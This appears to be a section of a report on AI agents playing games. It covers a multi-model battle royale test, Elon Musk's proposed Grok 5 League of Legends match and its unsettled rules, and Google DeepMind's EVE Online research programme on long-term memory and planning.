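| Practice | Two minutes of play | 100 actions | No fixed amount, but extra actions lower the score |
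| New to the model | Private copies of popular games | Mostly well-known games | Original games, most of them not public |
| Other people or agents | None | None | None |

Nobody in these benchmarks tries to outwit the model or depends on it as a partner. Ying and colleagues list games that require more complex social reasoning as one of their next steps.

In *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, Liang (2026) describes running a small test in which eleven language models played 30 games of a two-dimensional battle royale, each fought until one model was left. Liang works for OpenRouter, a company that sells access to language models. Grok 4.1 Fast won 43% of the games, when an equal share would have been 9%, and three models never won. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept asking its rivals to team up and told them where it was. This habit might be useful with trustworthy partners but is dangerous in a battle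 royale, and a single-player benchmark could not have revealed it. However, no people took part, and each model always faced the same ten rivals.

### The Grok 5 challenge

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a test with much stronger opponents. He wanted Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI, to play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. Like Dota 2, the game has two teams of five.

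Musk set two restrictions, which *TLoL* (2025) quotes. Grok could see the game only through a camera pointed at the monitor, with vision no better than normal human eyesight, and it could not react or click faster than a human. VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* adds that Grok would have no access to the game's code or data. These terms would have ruled out the kind of numerical input OpenAI Five used and addressed the complaints about AlphaStar's first matches.

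Musk's two restrictions on Grok left other conditions of the match open. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reported that the date and the human team were undecided, and interpreted the speed limit as average human ability. An average person is much slower than a professional, so the choice between the two standards could decide the match. The restrictions also did not specify how many games the teams would play, which characters they could use, or whether the human players could practise against Grok beforehand. It was also unclear whether one model would control all five characters or five copies would have to communicate as human teammates do.

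The South Korean team T1 replied "We are ready, R U?", according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok*. But as of 5 December 2026, there was no report that the match had taken place. *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026) reports that Musk said in August that Grok 5 would come out before the end of the year. The Groktimus broadcast in December involved a different game, in which people were the agent's teammates.

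Musk also claimed that Grok 5 could play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting. ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to learn a game by experimenting, and Grok 4.7, the newest xAI model in ARC Prize's list, scored 10.05% in September. Grok 5 may score much higher, as GPT-6 did compared with GPT-5.6, but no public test yet supports the claim.

### EVE Online, a world without restarts

A League of Legends match ends in less than an hour, and the next one starts afresh. The space game EVE Online has run continuously since 2003, with thousands of players sharing one universe, where they trade, form alliances, spy on one another and fight wars over star systems. In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced a research partnership with the game's developer, Fenris Creations (formerly CCP Games). It also invested an undisclosed sum in the studio, according to heise online's *"Eve Online": Google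 DeepMind to use Sci-Fi game as research environment*.

Moufarek and Bolton set out the research programme in August. It targets four abilities:

- Continual learning, which means acquiring new skills without losing old ones.
- Memory over periods much longer than a model's present context can hold.
- Planning over weeks, months or years.
- Dealing with many other players through cooperation, competition, negotiation and trade.

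Current agents are far from having the long-term memory this requires. *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of "Living Games" to the Test* (Scarr, 2026) contrasts EVE's demands with SIMA 2's short memory. An EVE player may need to remember which ally broke a promise several months earlier.

Planning over months is also difficult for the methods that worked in shorter games. OpenAI Five made a decision every 0.133 seconds. At that rate, 30 days contain about 19 million decisions, and a reward at the end keeps half its value only if the discount factor is about 0.99999996. An agent that made one decision a minute would still make 43,200 decisions and need a discount factor of 0.999984. Agent57's longest horizon was about 10,000 decisions.

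EVE also lacks conveniences that earlier projects relied on. DQN could restart a game after every loss, and OpenAI Five could play thousands of games in parallel, but EVE has one shared universe that nobody can rewind. Pluribus began every hand with the same number of chips, while an EVE player who loses a fleet or a good reputation must continue without it. EVE has no final score either, so the agent or its designers must decide what counts as success.

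These features also make EVE difficult to use as a test. If an agent became rich within a year, researchers could not replay that year to find out whether it had been skilful or lucky. They could start several agents and a group of new human players at the same time and compare their progress, but they would all affect the same economy.

The programme begins with an offline copy of EVE Online. Researchers can in principle save the copy, restart it and run several at once, as they could with earlier games. But it lacks the players whose decisions drive the live game's economy and politics, and Moufarek and Bolton do not explain what will replace them. Success at this stage could show that an agent remembers and plans over long periods, but not that it can handle human rivals.

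The second stage uses EVE Frontier, a related game in which people and agents would share a persistent world. Players can program some of its structures, so the rules may change while an agent is playing. Google DeepMind would consider bringing agents to live EVE Online, or to the first-person shooter EVE Vanguard, only once the agents' abilities are mature.

Moufarek and Bolton report no results from agents playing any of these games. The only product they describe is Aura Guidance, which uses Gemini to give new players advice based on earlier questions and answers from the game's help channel.
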